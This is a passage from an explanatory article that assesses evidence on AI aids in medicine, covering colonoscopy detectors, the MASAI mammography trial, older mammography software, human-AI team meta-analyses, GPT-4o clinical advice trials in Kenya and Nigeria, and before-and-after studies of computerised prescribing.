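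| | Detector first | Standard first |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 116 | 114 |
| Adenomas found at the first examination | 208 | 167 |
| Adenomas found only at the second | 38 | 80 |
| Miss rate | 15.5% | 32.4% |

The detector roughly halved the miss rate. It also cut from 13 to 3 the number of patients whose first examination found nothing but whose second found an adenoma. Other trials had similar results. In the meta-analysis by Maida, Marasco and colleagues, *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence assisted colonoscopy on adenoma and polyp miss rate*, the miss rate with AI was 0.48 times the rate without it (0.39 to 0.58) in screening and surveillance.

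The halving somewhat overstates the detector's benefit. In Wallace's trial, doctors with the detector rechecked the standard examinations, while doctors without it rechecked the examinations done with it. The examinations done with the detector therefore got the weaker check, which would find a smaller share of their misses. A rough correction assumes that both groups of patients had the same number of adenomas, and that each kind of examination finds the same share of the adenomas the other missed as it finds of all adenomas. Under these assumptions, the table fits a total of about 270 adenomas per group and true miss rates of about 23% with the detector and 38% without it, a reduction of two-fifths. Both examinations would have missed about 24 adenomas in each group.

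Twenty-four is probably too low, because some adenomas are hard to find in every examination. *A computer-aided system improves the performance of endoscopists in detecting colorectal polyps* mentions lesions hidden behind folds of the bowel or food debris. A detector can't mark a lesion that isn't on the screen, and a doctor who repeats the same route may miss the same spot. Another problem is that doctors may learn from the first examination or behave differently during the second, according to *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma*.

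Most of the benefit was in small adenomas. The miss rate for those of 5 mm or less fell from 35.8% to 15.9%, but The Hospitalist reports no difference for those of 6 mm or more. An older review cited in *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy for Detection of Colon Polyps* put the miss rate for adenomas of at least 10 mm at only 2.1%, so a trial with 230 patients had little chance of showing an improvement. Mayo Clinic's *AI-assisted colonoscopies reduce miss rate by 50 percent* says that larger studies are needed for advanced adenomas. The trial therefore can't show that making fewer errors kept patients safer. Cosmo Artificial Intelligence funded the trial, and its lead investigator has ties to Medtronic, whose detector the trial tested.

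The miss rate doesn't count false alarms, such as harmless tissue that a doctor removes because the detector marked it. A single day of examinations also can't show whether doctors who use a detector for months become worse at examining patients without it. Before-and-after studies are needed to test that.

### Waiting for the cancers that screening missed

In mammography screening, only women whom radiologists call back get further tests, so researchers have no immediate reference standard for most women. They can instead count interval cancers, which are breast cancers diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

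The largest result of this kind comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. In the AI group, software marked suspicious areas and gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*). *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. The detection rates in this table are from an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

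| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer given a normal result) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported 12% fewer interval cancers, 82 against 93. The count is correct, but the difference could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.65 to 1.18. The main aim of the trial, MASAI, was to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did so, with an upper limit of 18%. MASAI established that radiologists could do 44% less reading without a large rise in interval cancers. It is still uncertain whether the AI prevents any, even after a trial with more than 100,000 women.

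The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but most of it came from finding more cancers at screening rather than from a reduction in interval cancers. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. If the AI group had had the same rate of interval cancers as the standard group, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%.

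Adding the first two rows gives about 8.0 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.8 in the standard group, although random assignment should have made the true numbers nearly equal. Without AI, some of the extra cancers would presumably have been found more than two years later. Others might never have caused harm, in which case finding them was overdiagnosis. The expert panel leans towards a real benefit because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds could settle the question, because they should find fewer cancers in the AI group if the AI only brought diagnoses forward.

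An interval cancer isn't always the result of a reading error. Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), in *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, had two radiologists review the earlier mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers and sort them into clear misses, cases with minimal signs, and true negatives, where the earlier reading had been correct. Counting all interval cancers as errors makes any improvement in reading harder to see. The count also leaves out slow-growing cancers that readers miss in one screening round and find in the next.

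MASAI compared two complete screening workflows, so r and m can't be estimated separately from its results. The extra detections may have come from the AI's marks on the images, from radiologists looking more carefully at exams with high AI risk scores, or from reserving the second reader for those exams.

### Why older mammography aids disappointed

An earlier generation of software for mammograms had also looked promising. US regulators approved it in 1998, and by 2008 radiologists were using it on 74% of mammograms, according to *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*. The same review cites three observational studies of the software in practice, and none showed a clear benefit. Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied community clinics between 1998 and 2002 and found that radiologists were less accurate with the software than without it. A 2011 study found that it led to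 more recalls without catching more cancers or catching them at an earlier stage. Lehman and colleagues (2015) found no benefit in routine use either. Because the studies were observational, clinics that bought the software may have differed from the others in ways that affected the results.

A reader study from the software's early years helps to explain this. In *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, 19 radiologists read 120 earlier mammograms that had been passed as normal, including 31 from women who later had interval cancers. The radiologists identified the cancer in 32.2% of readings without the software and 42.1% with it. They also recalled women without cancer more often, with the rate rising from 16.9% of readings to 23.9%. The software added 58 detections and 118 false recalls, or about two false recalls for each additional detection.

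That trade-off looks worse when we allow for how rare cancer is. A quarter of the women in the study had cancer, compared with about 7 in 1,000 in MASAI's standard group. If the same changes applied to 1,000 ordinary women, the software would add about 0.7 detections and 70 false recalls, or 100 false recalls for each extra cancer detected. The real figures would differ because people behave differently in a test than at work. These radiologists recalled 17% of healthy women even without the software, while the rate in MASAI was 1.5%. Even so, a test filled with positive cases will always understate the number of false alarms for each extra detection.

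The software also made an average of 2.8 marks per case and put at least one on 82% of the mammograms without cancer. A radiologist who dismisses many false marks may well dismiss a correct one too, which would lower r. The software was also worse at marking subtle cancers, where radiologists most needed help. It marked 10 of the 11 cancers that reviewers considered clear misses, but only 5 of the 20 that had shown minimal signs. The film-era detector in the earlier reanalysis had the same weakness.

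MASAI's software did better, since specificity didn't fall, but other newer aids may not. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis of AI for three-dimensional mammograms, found no significant improvement when either junior or senior radiologists used the AI.

### Beating the person and beating the better of the two

In Goh's trial, doctors with GPT-4 did slightly better than doctors without it but much worse than GPT-4 alone. Whether a result counts as a success, in this trial and in human-AI studies generally, depends on whether people with AI are compared with people alone or with the AI alone.

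*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments from medicine and other fields, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (0.53 to 0.74), but worse than either people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 standard deviations (0.07 to 0.39).

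The accounting for yes-or-no decisions shows how both can be true. To beat the AI, and not just the unaided person, the pair has to reject more wrong advice than right advice:

(1 − e) × q × (1 − m) > e × (1 − q) × (1 − r)

In the invented example, the novice rejects 28 of the aid's wrong recommendations per 1,000 decisions, but also 95 right ones. The novice therefore makes 117 errors with the aid, which is fewer than the 200 the novice would make alone but many more than the 50 the aid would make alone. The expert rejects about 35 wrong recommendations and only 5 right ones, and so makes about 20 errors, which is fewer than the aid alone but more than the 10 the expert would make alone.

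Some real pairs of a person and an AI do better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same set-up for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues found the same pattern in their meta-analysis. On average, pairs beat the person by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better than the AI, and fell short of the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. If so, pairs will beat the AI less often as AI systems improve, even while people continue to gain from using them.

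For most decisions about safety, the relevant comparison is between people with and without the AI, because law, ethics or the nature of the work rules out leaving the AI in charge. Comparing people who use the AI with the AI alone is still informative, because it shows how much good advice they reject.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) question whether that waste is permanent. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, they went back to the same 74 papers and found that only 10 had any condition in which participants learned the right answer after each case. The typical experiment was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice. Without feedback, people who saw the AI's explanations did worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.31 standard deviations (0.11 to 0.48). People given both feedback and explanations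 did better by 0.30, but the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so the advantage may not be real. No experiment had varied feedback deliberately, and the studies that gave it may have differed in other ways.

If feedback does turn out to matter, many clinicians are in a poor position to benefit from it. A radiologist may wait up to two years to learn that they misread a mammogram, and an endoscopist normally never learns about an adenoma they missed behind a fold in the colon.

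## Trials of language-model advice in working clinics

An LLM that reads a clinician's notes during a visit can point out a suspected mistake before the patient leaves. Researchers have tested this with real patients in Kenya and Nigeria. Two of the studies took place in the same Kenyan clinics with nearly the same software. The first found fewer errors when clinicians used the LLM, and the second found no clear effect on patients' outcomes. The results may differ partly because the studies used different reference standards. In the first, physicians looked for errors in the notes, and in the second, researchers followed up the patients. In the Nigerian study, physicians who had examined the patients and outside readers rated the same plans, so their judgments could be compared directly.

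### Fewer errors in the notes

Penda Health runs 16 primary-care clinics in and around Nairobi. Patients there mostly see clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and a supervised internship but no medical degree. Penda built a tool called AI Consult into its electronic records. When an officer finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis, it sends the notes so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. A green tick means GPT-4o found no problem. A yellow bell comes with a comment that the officer can ignore. A red alert opens a window that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, though the officer still makes every decision.

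In early 2025 Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compares the 57 officers who had it with the 49 who did not. The paper gives a total of 39,849 visits, but its two groups add up to 39,579. The software also ran silently for the comparison group, so the researchers knew which alerts those officers would have seen.

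A panel of 108 physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, judged a random sample of 5,666 visits from the notes alone, without knowing which officers had the tool. The physicians scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. This table covers the main study period, from 1 March to 18 April. The error rates are calculated from the relative reductions and the published number of visits needed to prevent one error.

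| Part of the visit | Errors without the tool | Errors with it | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 28% | 19% | 32% (22 to 41) |
| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7 to 18) |

Even when clinicians had the tool, the physicians rating the visits found a treatment error in about half of them. This is partly because the raters used a strict standard, which they did not apply consistently. Two physicians independently rated 1,387 of the visits, and they agreed on whether the treatment contained an error only modestly more often than chance would predict (a kappa of 0.22, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Random disagreement of this kind doesn't favour either group, but it usually makes a real difference between them look smaller.

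A shared preference for fuller notes would be a bigger problem, because it could produce an apparent difference where there was none. By the end of the study, the median note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. The largest improvement was in history-taking, where a reader can't tell whether the officer didn't ask a question or just didn't write down the answer. When GPT-4.1 and o3, two other OpenAI models, rated the notes, their ratings showed larger reductions in treatment errors (21.5% and 19.1%) than the physicians' ratings had. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because an LLM had also been checking the notes while the officers wrote them.

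Some improvements went beyond wording, as the physicians also recorded fewer wrong medicines and fewer wrong main diagnoses in the group with the tool. But a reader uses the symptoms in the note to judge whether a medicine is wrong, so a fuller note can make the same prescription look better justified.

OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis and writing. It also advised on the tool's further development, according to OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025). Several of the researchers worked for Penda. The blinded ratings offer some protection against bias, but a study by people with no stake in the product would be more convincing.

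### Learning from alerts, or learning to avoid them

In February, the first month, officers often ignored the alerts. Between 35% and 40% of visits in both groups initially ended with an unresolved red alert, counting the silent alerts in the comparison group. Penda then appointed an enthusiastic colleague in each clinic to promote the tool, coached officers individually, and showed them how often they left red alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The share of visits with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at about 40% among the others.

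The effect on rated errors also grew. In February, the group with the tool made only 4.3% fewer treatment errors (95% interval −3.0 to 11.1) and 6.4% fewer diagnostic errors (−5.6 to 17.1). Penda aimed its coaching at the officers who had the tool, so the larger reductions in the table are the combined effect of the software and the coaching. A clinic that only installed the software might get results closer to February's.

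Officers with the tool also began to trigger fewer red alerts. The share of visits in which the first alert in any category was red fell from 45% to 35% with the tool, while it stayed between 45% and 50% without it. Korom and colleagues think the officers had learned to avoid common mistakes. If so, their unaided error rate (e in the earlier accounting) fell, and the benefit could outlast the tool.

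The officers may also have learned to write notes that avoided alerts. For example, Penda had instructed GPT-4o to raise a red alert when vital signs were missing, so an officer could prevent that alert by entering them sooner. Recording vital signs is good practice, but it is a different skill from choosing the right drug. The fall of 10 to 15 percentage points in first red alerts about treatment is better evidence of clinical learning, though GPT-4o was again judging from the notes. Switching the tool off for some of the officers and rating their next few hundred visits would have tested whether their clinical skills had improved.

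Patients' own reports, however, showed no clear benefit from the tool. Staff telephoned patients after eight days and reached fewer than 40% of them. Of those reached, 3.8% in the group with the tool and 4.3% in the group without it were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Visits also took longer with the tool (a median of 16.4 minutes, compared with 13.0 without it).

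Whether patients sought further care outside Penda was a poor guide to the quality of the care they had received there. Among patients who had received a medicine the physicians judged inappropriate, 7.9% sought outside care, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones. Perhaps people who want an antibiotic and get one go home satisfied. A study that treated outside visits as a sign of error would have rated inappropriate prescribing as better care.

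### Treatment failures in the same clinics

The second Kenyan study began on 22 April 2025, four days after the first ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported the results in 2026 in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The trial covered all 16 Penda clinics and used a newer release of GPT-4o. It randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues also cite two other randomised trials from 2026, one of a chatbot for primary care and one of a chatbot that helps with referrals to specialists.

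The trial is cluster-randomised, so all of an officer's patients are in the same group. Assigning patients individually would have made each officer switch between working with and without the tool, and anything the officer learned from its alerts would have carried over to patients seen without it. But patients of the same officer tend to have similar outcomes, so each extra patient adds less information. To allow for this, the researchers enrolled 1.5 times as many patients as they would have needed if the outcomes had been independent.

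Penda has only a little over 100 clinical officers, so many of them presumably took part in both studies. Some members of the trial's comparison group may therefore have spent the previous weeks learning from AI Consult. If they kept any of what they learned, the trial underestimates the tool's effect.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, unplanned emergency or higher-level care, and safety events such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. An officer could hardly improve this result by writing a longer note. Research assistants telephoned patients on days 3 and 14, and two physicians from a panel of six independently reviewed each reported event. Neither the assistants nor the physicians knew which group a patient was in.

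The trial enrolled 9,691 patients and analysed 9,347. Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the aid (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The odds of failure (patients with a failure divided by patients without one) were 1.08 times as high with the aid as without it. After adjustment for clinic and officer, this odds ratio was 0.77 (95% interval 0.55 to 1.08), which would mean 23% lower odds with the aid, but the interval also includes no effect and a small increase.

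Agweyu and colleagues do not explain why the raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, but the uneven split of patients across clinics may be the reason. By their counts, the Zimmerman clinic supplied 23% of the patients seen with the aid and 9% of those seen without it, while Pipeline supplied 2% and 13%. If some clinics have sicker patients, or patients who report problems more readily, a group with more patients from those clinics will have more failures even if the aid has no effect. The invented example that follows has one clinic with a high failure rate and one with a low rate.

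| Treatment failures (invented numbers) | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with many failures | 18 of 600 (3%) | 12 of 300 (4%) |
| Clinic with few failures | 3 of 400 (0.75%) | 7 of 700 (1%) |
| Both clinics together | 21 of 1,000 (2.1%) | 19 of 1,000 (1.9%) |

The aid prevents a quarter of failures in each clinic, but the combined failure rate is higher with the aid because most patients treated with it were at the clinic where failures were more common. Adjusting for the clinic removes this distortion by comparing patients within each clinic. Adjusting for the officer works similarly. A busy officer with unusually many failures can raise a whole group's raw total, and the adjustment attributes part of that excess to the officer instead of the aid.

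The adjusted figure is the better estimate, since the aid can't have caused the imbalance between clinics. It is still fragile, because 196 failures among 103 officers, or about two each, provide little information about how officers differ. The estimates favoured the aid in 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker support than separate estimates would give, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average. The 2025 study had less of a problem with imbalance between clinics because it split the officers within each clinic.

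The notes improved again. Experts rated 2,000 visits, and visits with the aid had higher odds of a better rating for the appropriateness of the diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74, 1.28 to 2.36), the treatment plan (1.71, 1.25 to 2.34) and the completeness of the note (1.68, 1.24 to 2.27). However, the software let officers copy its suggestions into the record, so the experts may have been rating some of GPT-4o's writing.

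Most measures of the care officers gave, as distinct from the quality of their notes, differed little with the aid. Among patients with a fever, 42% with the aid and 46% without it received correct antibiotic treatment, which could be the right antibiotic or none. Officers newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of eligible patients with the aid and 5.5% without it. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the interval for antibiotics (odds ratio 0.86, 0.48 to 1.55) is too wide to rule out a useful improvement. In an analysis that the researchers added afterwards, spending on antibiotics was 15 US cents lower per patient with the aid (4 to 25 cents), against a cost of about 4 cents for running GPT-4o.

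### A thousand red alerts

The trial's expert panel also reviewed 1,000 red alerts. It rated 91.8% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4.0% neutral, and 4.2% unsafe or inappropriate (3.1% somewhat and 1.1% clearly).

Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought that only 28.4% of these decisions were justified. It objected to 716 decisions. Officers had rejected the advice outright in only 232 cases, so at least 484 of the objections concerned cases where they had followed some or all of it. In most of these, the officer had presumably made one recommended change but skipped another that the panel considered necessary. Counting each alert only as accepted or dismissed would miss these omissions.

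The 4.2% figure covers only the red alerts. Green ticks are also advice, so it should not be used as the advice error rate, q, for the whole system. In the 2025 study, the physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits where the last signal about treatment was red and in 34% of those where it was green. By the physicians' strict standard, then, the green tick was wrong about a third of the time. For the choice of tests, error rates were about the same after either colour, at 29% of visits that ended on red and 31% of those that ended on green.

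An officer who takes the green tick as clearance could therefore miss many errors. Neither Kenyan study shows how often that happened, because both measure only the tool's net effect.

### A second examination of the same patient

Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, tried to overcome the limits of the written record. Their working paper, which has not been peer reviewed, covers 660 patient visits at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, between January and May 2025. The 21 health workers held three-year diplomas and normally worked under a nurse or physician.

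At each visit, a health worker interviewed the patient and drafted a plan with a diagnosis, tests and prescriptions. An LLM commented on the draft, and the worker could then revise it. Next, a physician at the clinic independently examined and treated the same patient, so neither of the worker's plans determined the patient's care. Research staff offered extra tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms. Finally, the physician rated the worker's original and revised plans in random order, without being told which was which.

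This draft-then-revise design is efficient because each patient provides both a draft and a revision to compare. Differences between patients, clinics or workers therefore can't distort the result as they did in the Kenyan trial. Researchers can also count good and bad changes separately.

As in some of the earlier experiments, the workers answered before seeing the advice, which may have protected them from being misled. Some of their changes may have come from taking a second look rather than from the advice. Workers who expect a second opinion may also take less care over the draft, and in the comparison the LLM would then appear to fix mistakes that it had indirectly caused.

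The workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, their diagnoses for 41% and their test orders for 33%. After 95% of visits, they reported that the advice had helped them provide better care. But the physicians who had examined the patients found an error in 64% of the original plans, and revision lowered that share by only 0.9 percentage points (95% interval for the change roughly −4 to +2).

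The plans improved slightly. The share that lacked a needed medicine fell by 2.5 percentage points from 38%, and the share that lacked needed care instructions fell by 2.2 points from 41%. But the number of tests that the physicians considered useless rose from 8 to about 10 per 100 patients. The revisions may also have prevented a few of the most harmful plans, but that result was not statistically significant at the 5% level.

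Abaluck and colleagues then gave the plans for 59 of these patients to academic physicians in Kano who had never met the patients. These reviewers saw the notes, the test results and the on-site physician's own plan. Two reviewers rated each patient's plans.

| The same 59 patients | Outside reviewers | On-site physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Original plans with an error | 63% | 93% |
| Revised plans with an error | 48% | 90% |
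| Original plan judged less harmful | 13% | 41% |
| Revised plan judged less harmful | 38% | 34% |

The outside reviewers clearly preferred the revised plans, but the on-site physicians did not. With only 59 patients, chance could account for much of the gap between the two groups on error rates, though the gap in preferences is firmer. The patients were also not typical, because the researchers had picked cases where the on-site physician thought that the original plan was very harmful or that revision had made a large difference in either direction.

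The researchers' review of the cases suggests that much of the disagreement between the outside reviewers and the on-site physicians was about high blood pressure. The LLM often recommended dealing with it, even though the clinics' instructions had told the LLM to treat it as a low priority. The outside reviewers thought the extra care would benefit patients a lot. The on-site physicians may have known that a patient had come about something else and was unlikely to keep taking the tablets, or they may have underestimated the long-term danger. In that case, the two groups disagreed about what counts as an error, which a physical examination doesn't settle, and the outside reviewers weren't necessarily misled by better writing.

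GPT-5's ratings also count against the simpler explanation, because they show that judging from the record doesn't always lead to a favourable verdict. Abaluck and colleagues had GPT-5 rate the harm from the plans for the larger group of patients. It too worked from the records without seeing the patients, but its ratings showed no significant improvement.

### The laboratory results

Laboratory tests are a useful check because they don't depend on anybody's opinion of the plan. The results were mixed. Advice reduced unnecessary malaria testing. The share of patients for whom workers ordered a malaria test that was negative, or that their symptoms did not call for, fell from 52% to 48%. For anaemia, workers added 27 tests and found one more case. That yield of about 4% was below the 11% of patients who had anaemia in the wider screening, so the advice was no better than picking patients at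 random. For urinary infection, they added 15 tests and also found one more case. The advice did not significantly change how often the plans matched the right treatment to these three conditions.

Workers lost one positive malaria test because of the LLM's advice. The advice was to make sure the test was positive before starting treatment, but the worker deleted the test and left the malaria drug in the plan. The accounting for yes-or-no decisions doesn't allow for correct advice that leads to a worse plan.

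The researchers also used GPT-5 to sort the LLM's recommendations by whether following them would bring a plan closer to the on-site physician's or take it further away. The LLM recommended 3.8 changes per patient, of which 53% would have brought the plan closer, 35% would have taken it further away and the rest had no clear effect. Workers followed 34% of the recommendations overall, and the rate can also be calculated separately for each kind of advice.

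| Type of recommendation | Followed when it brought the plan closer | Followed when it took the plan further away |
|---|---|---|
| Prescriptions | 52% | 35% |
| Laboratory tests | 48% | 45% |
| Advice for the patient | 34% | 11% |
| All recommendations | 37% | 34% |

If we treat the on-site physician's plan as correct, the columns are rough equivalents of the correction rate, r, and the misleading rate, m. The two rates are almost equal for laboratory tests, which fits the poor results for anaemia. Workers were better at recognising good advice about prescriptions. The overall rates are closer together than those for prescriptions because many helpful recommendations were to ask the patient another question or do another examination, which workers seldom did.

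Incomplete notes explain only a little of the bad advice. Abaluck and colleagues ran the LLM again with the physician's description of the patient in place of the worker's. Its recommendations about tests improved, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the worker's plan further from the physician's plan.

### Better notes, rare failures or a small benefit

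The simplest explanation for these differing results is that LLM advice improves clinical notes more than patient care. In both Kenyan studies, the benefit was clearest in people's ratings of the written record and smaller or absent in measures of prescribing and recovery. Agweyu and colleagues nevertheless describe the evidence for improved care as strong, citing the better diagnoses and treatment plans. That evidence comes from the notes, some of which GPT-4o may have helped to write.

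The lack of a clear effect on treatment failure is weak evidence against the tool. In the 2025 study, physicians found treatment errors in 57% of visits without the tool, while only 2% of patients in the trial had a treatment failure. Most rated errors evidently do no harm that shows up within two weeks. If the tool prevented 13% of treatment errors and treatment failures fell in proportion, the failure rate would drop from 2.0% to about 1.75%. This corresponds to an odds ratio of 0.87, which is well inside the trial's interval.

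The trial had too few patients to detect a change that small. The researchers designed it to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which would be a remarkably large effect for software that officers are free to ignore. Under the same planning assumptions, a trial would need more than 40,000 patients to confirm the estimated 23% reduction, and well over 100,000 to confirm a 13% reduction. Deaths and hospital admissions were rarer still, affecting 14 patients in the group with the aid and 17 in the other.

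So the trial is consistent with the 2025 error reductions being entirely real, and also with the tool having no benefit for patients. It makes a large benefit unlikely. Two weeks may also be too short to show a benefit, especially for conditions such as high blood pressure, where a missed diagnosis might cause harm years later.

The Nigerian study had a much more sensitive measure, and its on-site physicians' ratings rule out a fall of more than about 4 percentage points in plans with an error. The Kenyan raters reported falls of about 6 points for diagnosis and 7 for treatment. The choice of judge or Penda's coaching campaign may account for this difference. Before the campaign began, treatment errors fell by only 4.3% in relative terms, or about 2 points if the unaided error rate was the same as later. That is close to what the physicians in Nigeria saw. The Nigerian workers had no comparable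 campaign, and were trained to treat the advice as possibly flawed and adopt only what they agreed with.

The best explanation of all three studies is a small benefit that is larger where managers push people to use the tool. The evidence for this is thin, since the trial's interval and the Nigerian physicians' main rating are both consistent with no benefit. Newer models than GPT-4o should give better advice, as Agweyu and colleagues point out. But if workers follow only about a third of the good recommendations, as they did in Nigeria, even flawless advice would leave most of their mistakes uncorrected.

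## Before-and-after studies of deployed systems

Penda Health could randomly choose which clinical officers got its new tool, but most hospitals that replaced paper prescriptions with software switched entire wards or buildings at once. Researchers then compared the months before the switch with the months after. This kind of study requires little more than access to records, but the patients, the staff and the effort put into finding errors may also have changed between the two periods.

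Researchers have the longest experience of before-and-after studies with computerised order entry, in which a doctor selects the drug, dose and timing on a screen instead of writing them on a paper chart. Many of these systems include decision support, such as allergy warnings, but some only record the order.

### How researchers count prescribing errors

Hospital staff report very few of their errors, so researchers have to search for the rest. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events* (Nuckols, Smith-Spangler and colleagues, 2014) excluded studies that relied on incident reports alone, because such reports capture only 0.2% to 6% of events.

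The cheapest way to count errors is to use checks that hospitals already do. Pharmacists review orders, and researchers count the ones the pharmacists question or correct. In chart review, trained reviewers read patients' records afterwards, looking for wrong orders and signs of harm. Neither method finds a wrong dose that a nurse gave but nobody recorded. To find that kind of error, researchers watch nurses give drugs on the ward and compare what they see with the orders.

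Error counts depend heavily on the method and the definition of an error. In the studies that Nuckols and colleagues reviewed, the share of hospital stays or visits with a medication error before hospitals introduced the software ranged from 3.6% to 99.9%, which differences in the quality of care can hardly explain.

A before-and-after study can count errors strictly or leniently, as long as it counts them the same way throughout. Software makes this harder because reviewers may find a larger share of the errors in typed orders, which are easier to read and check. Reviewers can also be biased if they know which period a chart comes from. Of the 16 studies that Nuckols and colleagues pooled, only three gave any information on blinding the reviewers, and none reported how well the reviewers agreed.

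### Errors that disappeared and harm that didn't

In *Effect of computerized physician order entry and a team intervention*, an early study at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, Bates, Leape and colleagues (1998) counted serious medication errors that reached patients. According to AHRQ PSNet's summary (2011), the team used several manual methods to find these errors in two intensive care units and four general units.

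| Per 1,000 patient-days | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious errors that reached the patient | 10.7 | 4.9 | −55% |
| Those that caused harm | 4.7 | 3.9 | −17% |
| Those that could have caused harm but didn't | 6.0 | 1.0 | −84% |

Serious errors fell by more than half, a drop of 5.8 per 1,000 patient-days. Errors that harmed nobody accounted for 5.0 of that drop. The fall in harmful errors was small enough that it could be due to chance (P = 0.37).

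Whether an error hurts the patient is partly luck, so one might expect harmful and harmless errors to fall together. The software may have mostly stopped errors that were unlikely to do harm, or there may have been too few harmful errors to measure the change properly, but we can't tell which from the study.

The study did account for one simultaneous change, a different role for pharmacists on some units, which could have reduced errors by itself. Bates and colleagues randomly assigned this role to half of the units with the software, and the role made no additional difference.

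Nuckols and colleagues pooled studies from several countries to try to overcome the small numbers. Preventable adverse drug events were 0.47 times as common with order entry as with paper (95% interval 0.31 to 0.71), and medication errors were 0.46 times as common (0.35 to 0.60). On these figures, harm fell about as much as errors did. However, only six of the 16 studies measured harm, and 13 were simple before-and-after comparisons. The results for errors also ranged from a fall of 84% to a doubling.

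Two of the pooled studies found more errors after the software was introduced but significantly less preventable harm. Nuckols and colleagues suggest the software may have created new, mostly harmless errors, such as duplicate orders, while preventing more dangerous ones. Or the software may just have made errors easier to find. Somebody who looked only at the error counts would have thought the software had made care more dangerous.

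Hospitals with more errors at the start saw larger improvements. The predicted ratio of errors with the software to errors on paper was 1.90 where 3.6% of stays had an error at the start, and 0.08 where nearly all did. Nuckols and colleagues point out that a hospital with few errors has little to gain. But some of this pattern may be regression to the mean, which also made unlucky radiologists look like weak readers whom AI had helped. A hospital that by chance has unusually many errors in the months before the switch will probably have fewer in the months afterwards, even if the software has no effect.

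Earlier reviews found less evidence that these systems reduce harm. Nuckols and colleagues report that Shamliyan and colleagues found significant reductions in adverse drug events in only three of seven studies, and the 2003 review of twelve trials mentioned at the start concluded that most studies were too small to detect a change. The reviews disagree partly over which events to count. Shamliyan and colleagues looked at all adverse drug events, including reactions nobody could have prevented. If a quarter of adverse drug events were preventable (an invented figure), halving the preventable ones would reduce the total by only an eighth, and most studies would miss a change that small.

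I therefore don't think the reviews contradict each other. Order entry probably reduces preventable harm, but the size of the reduction is much less certain than the interval around 0.47 suggests, because that interval doesn't account for anything else the hospitals changed.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from advice. The error ratio was 0.44 for systems with decision support and 0.51 for systems without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. More sophisticated decision support did no better than the basic kind. Legible and complete orders may account for most of the improvement, in which case these studies provide little evidence about whether advice makes people safer. However, the comparison between systems is too imprecise to rule out a useful effect of advice, and hospitals with more advanced software probably differed in other ways.

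The same doubts apply to findings of harm. Nuckols and colleagues cite a 2005 report by Han and colleagues that deaths rose unexpectedly after the introduction of a commercial order-entry system. A before-and-after comparison can't by itself show whether the software, a badly managed launch or sicker patients caused such a rise.

### Starting wards at different times

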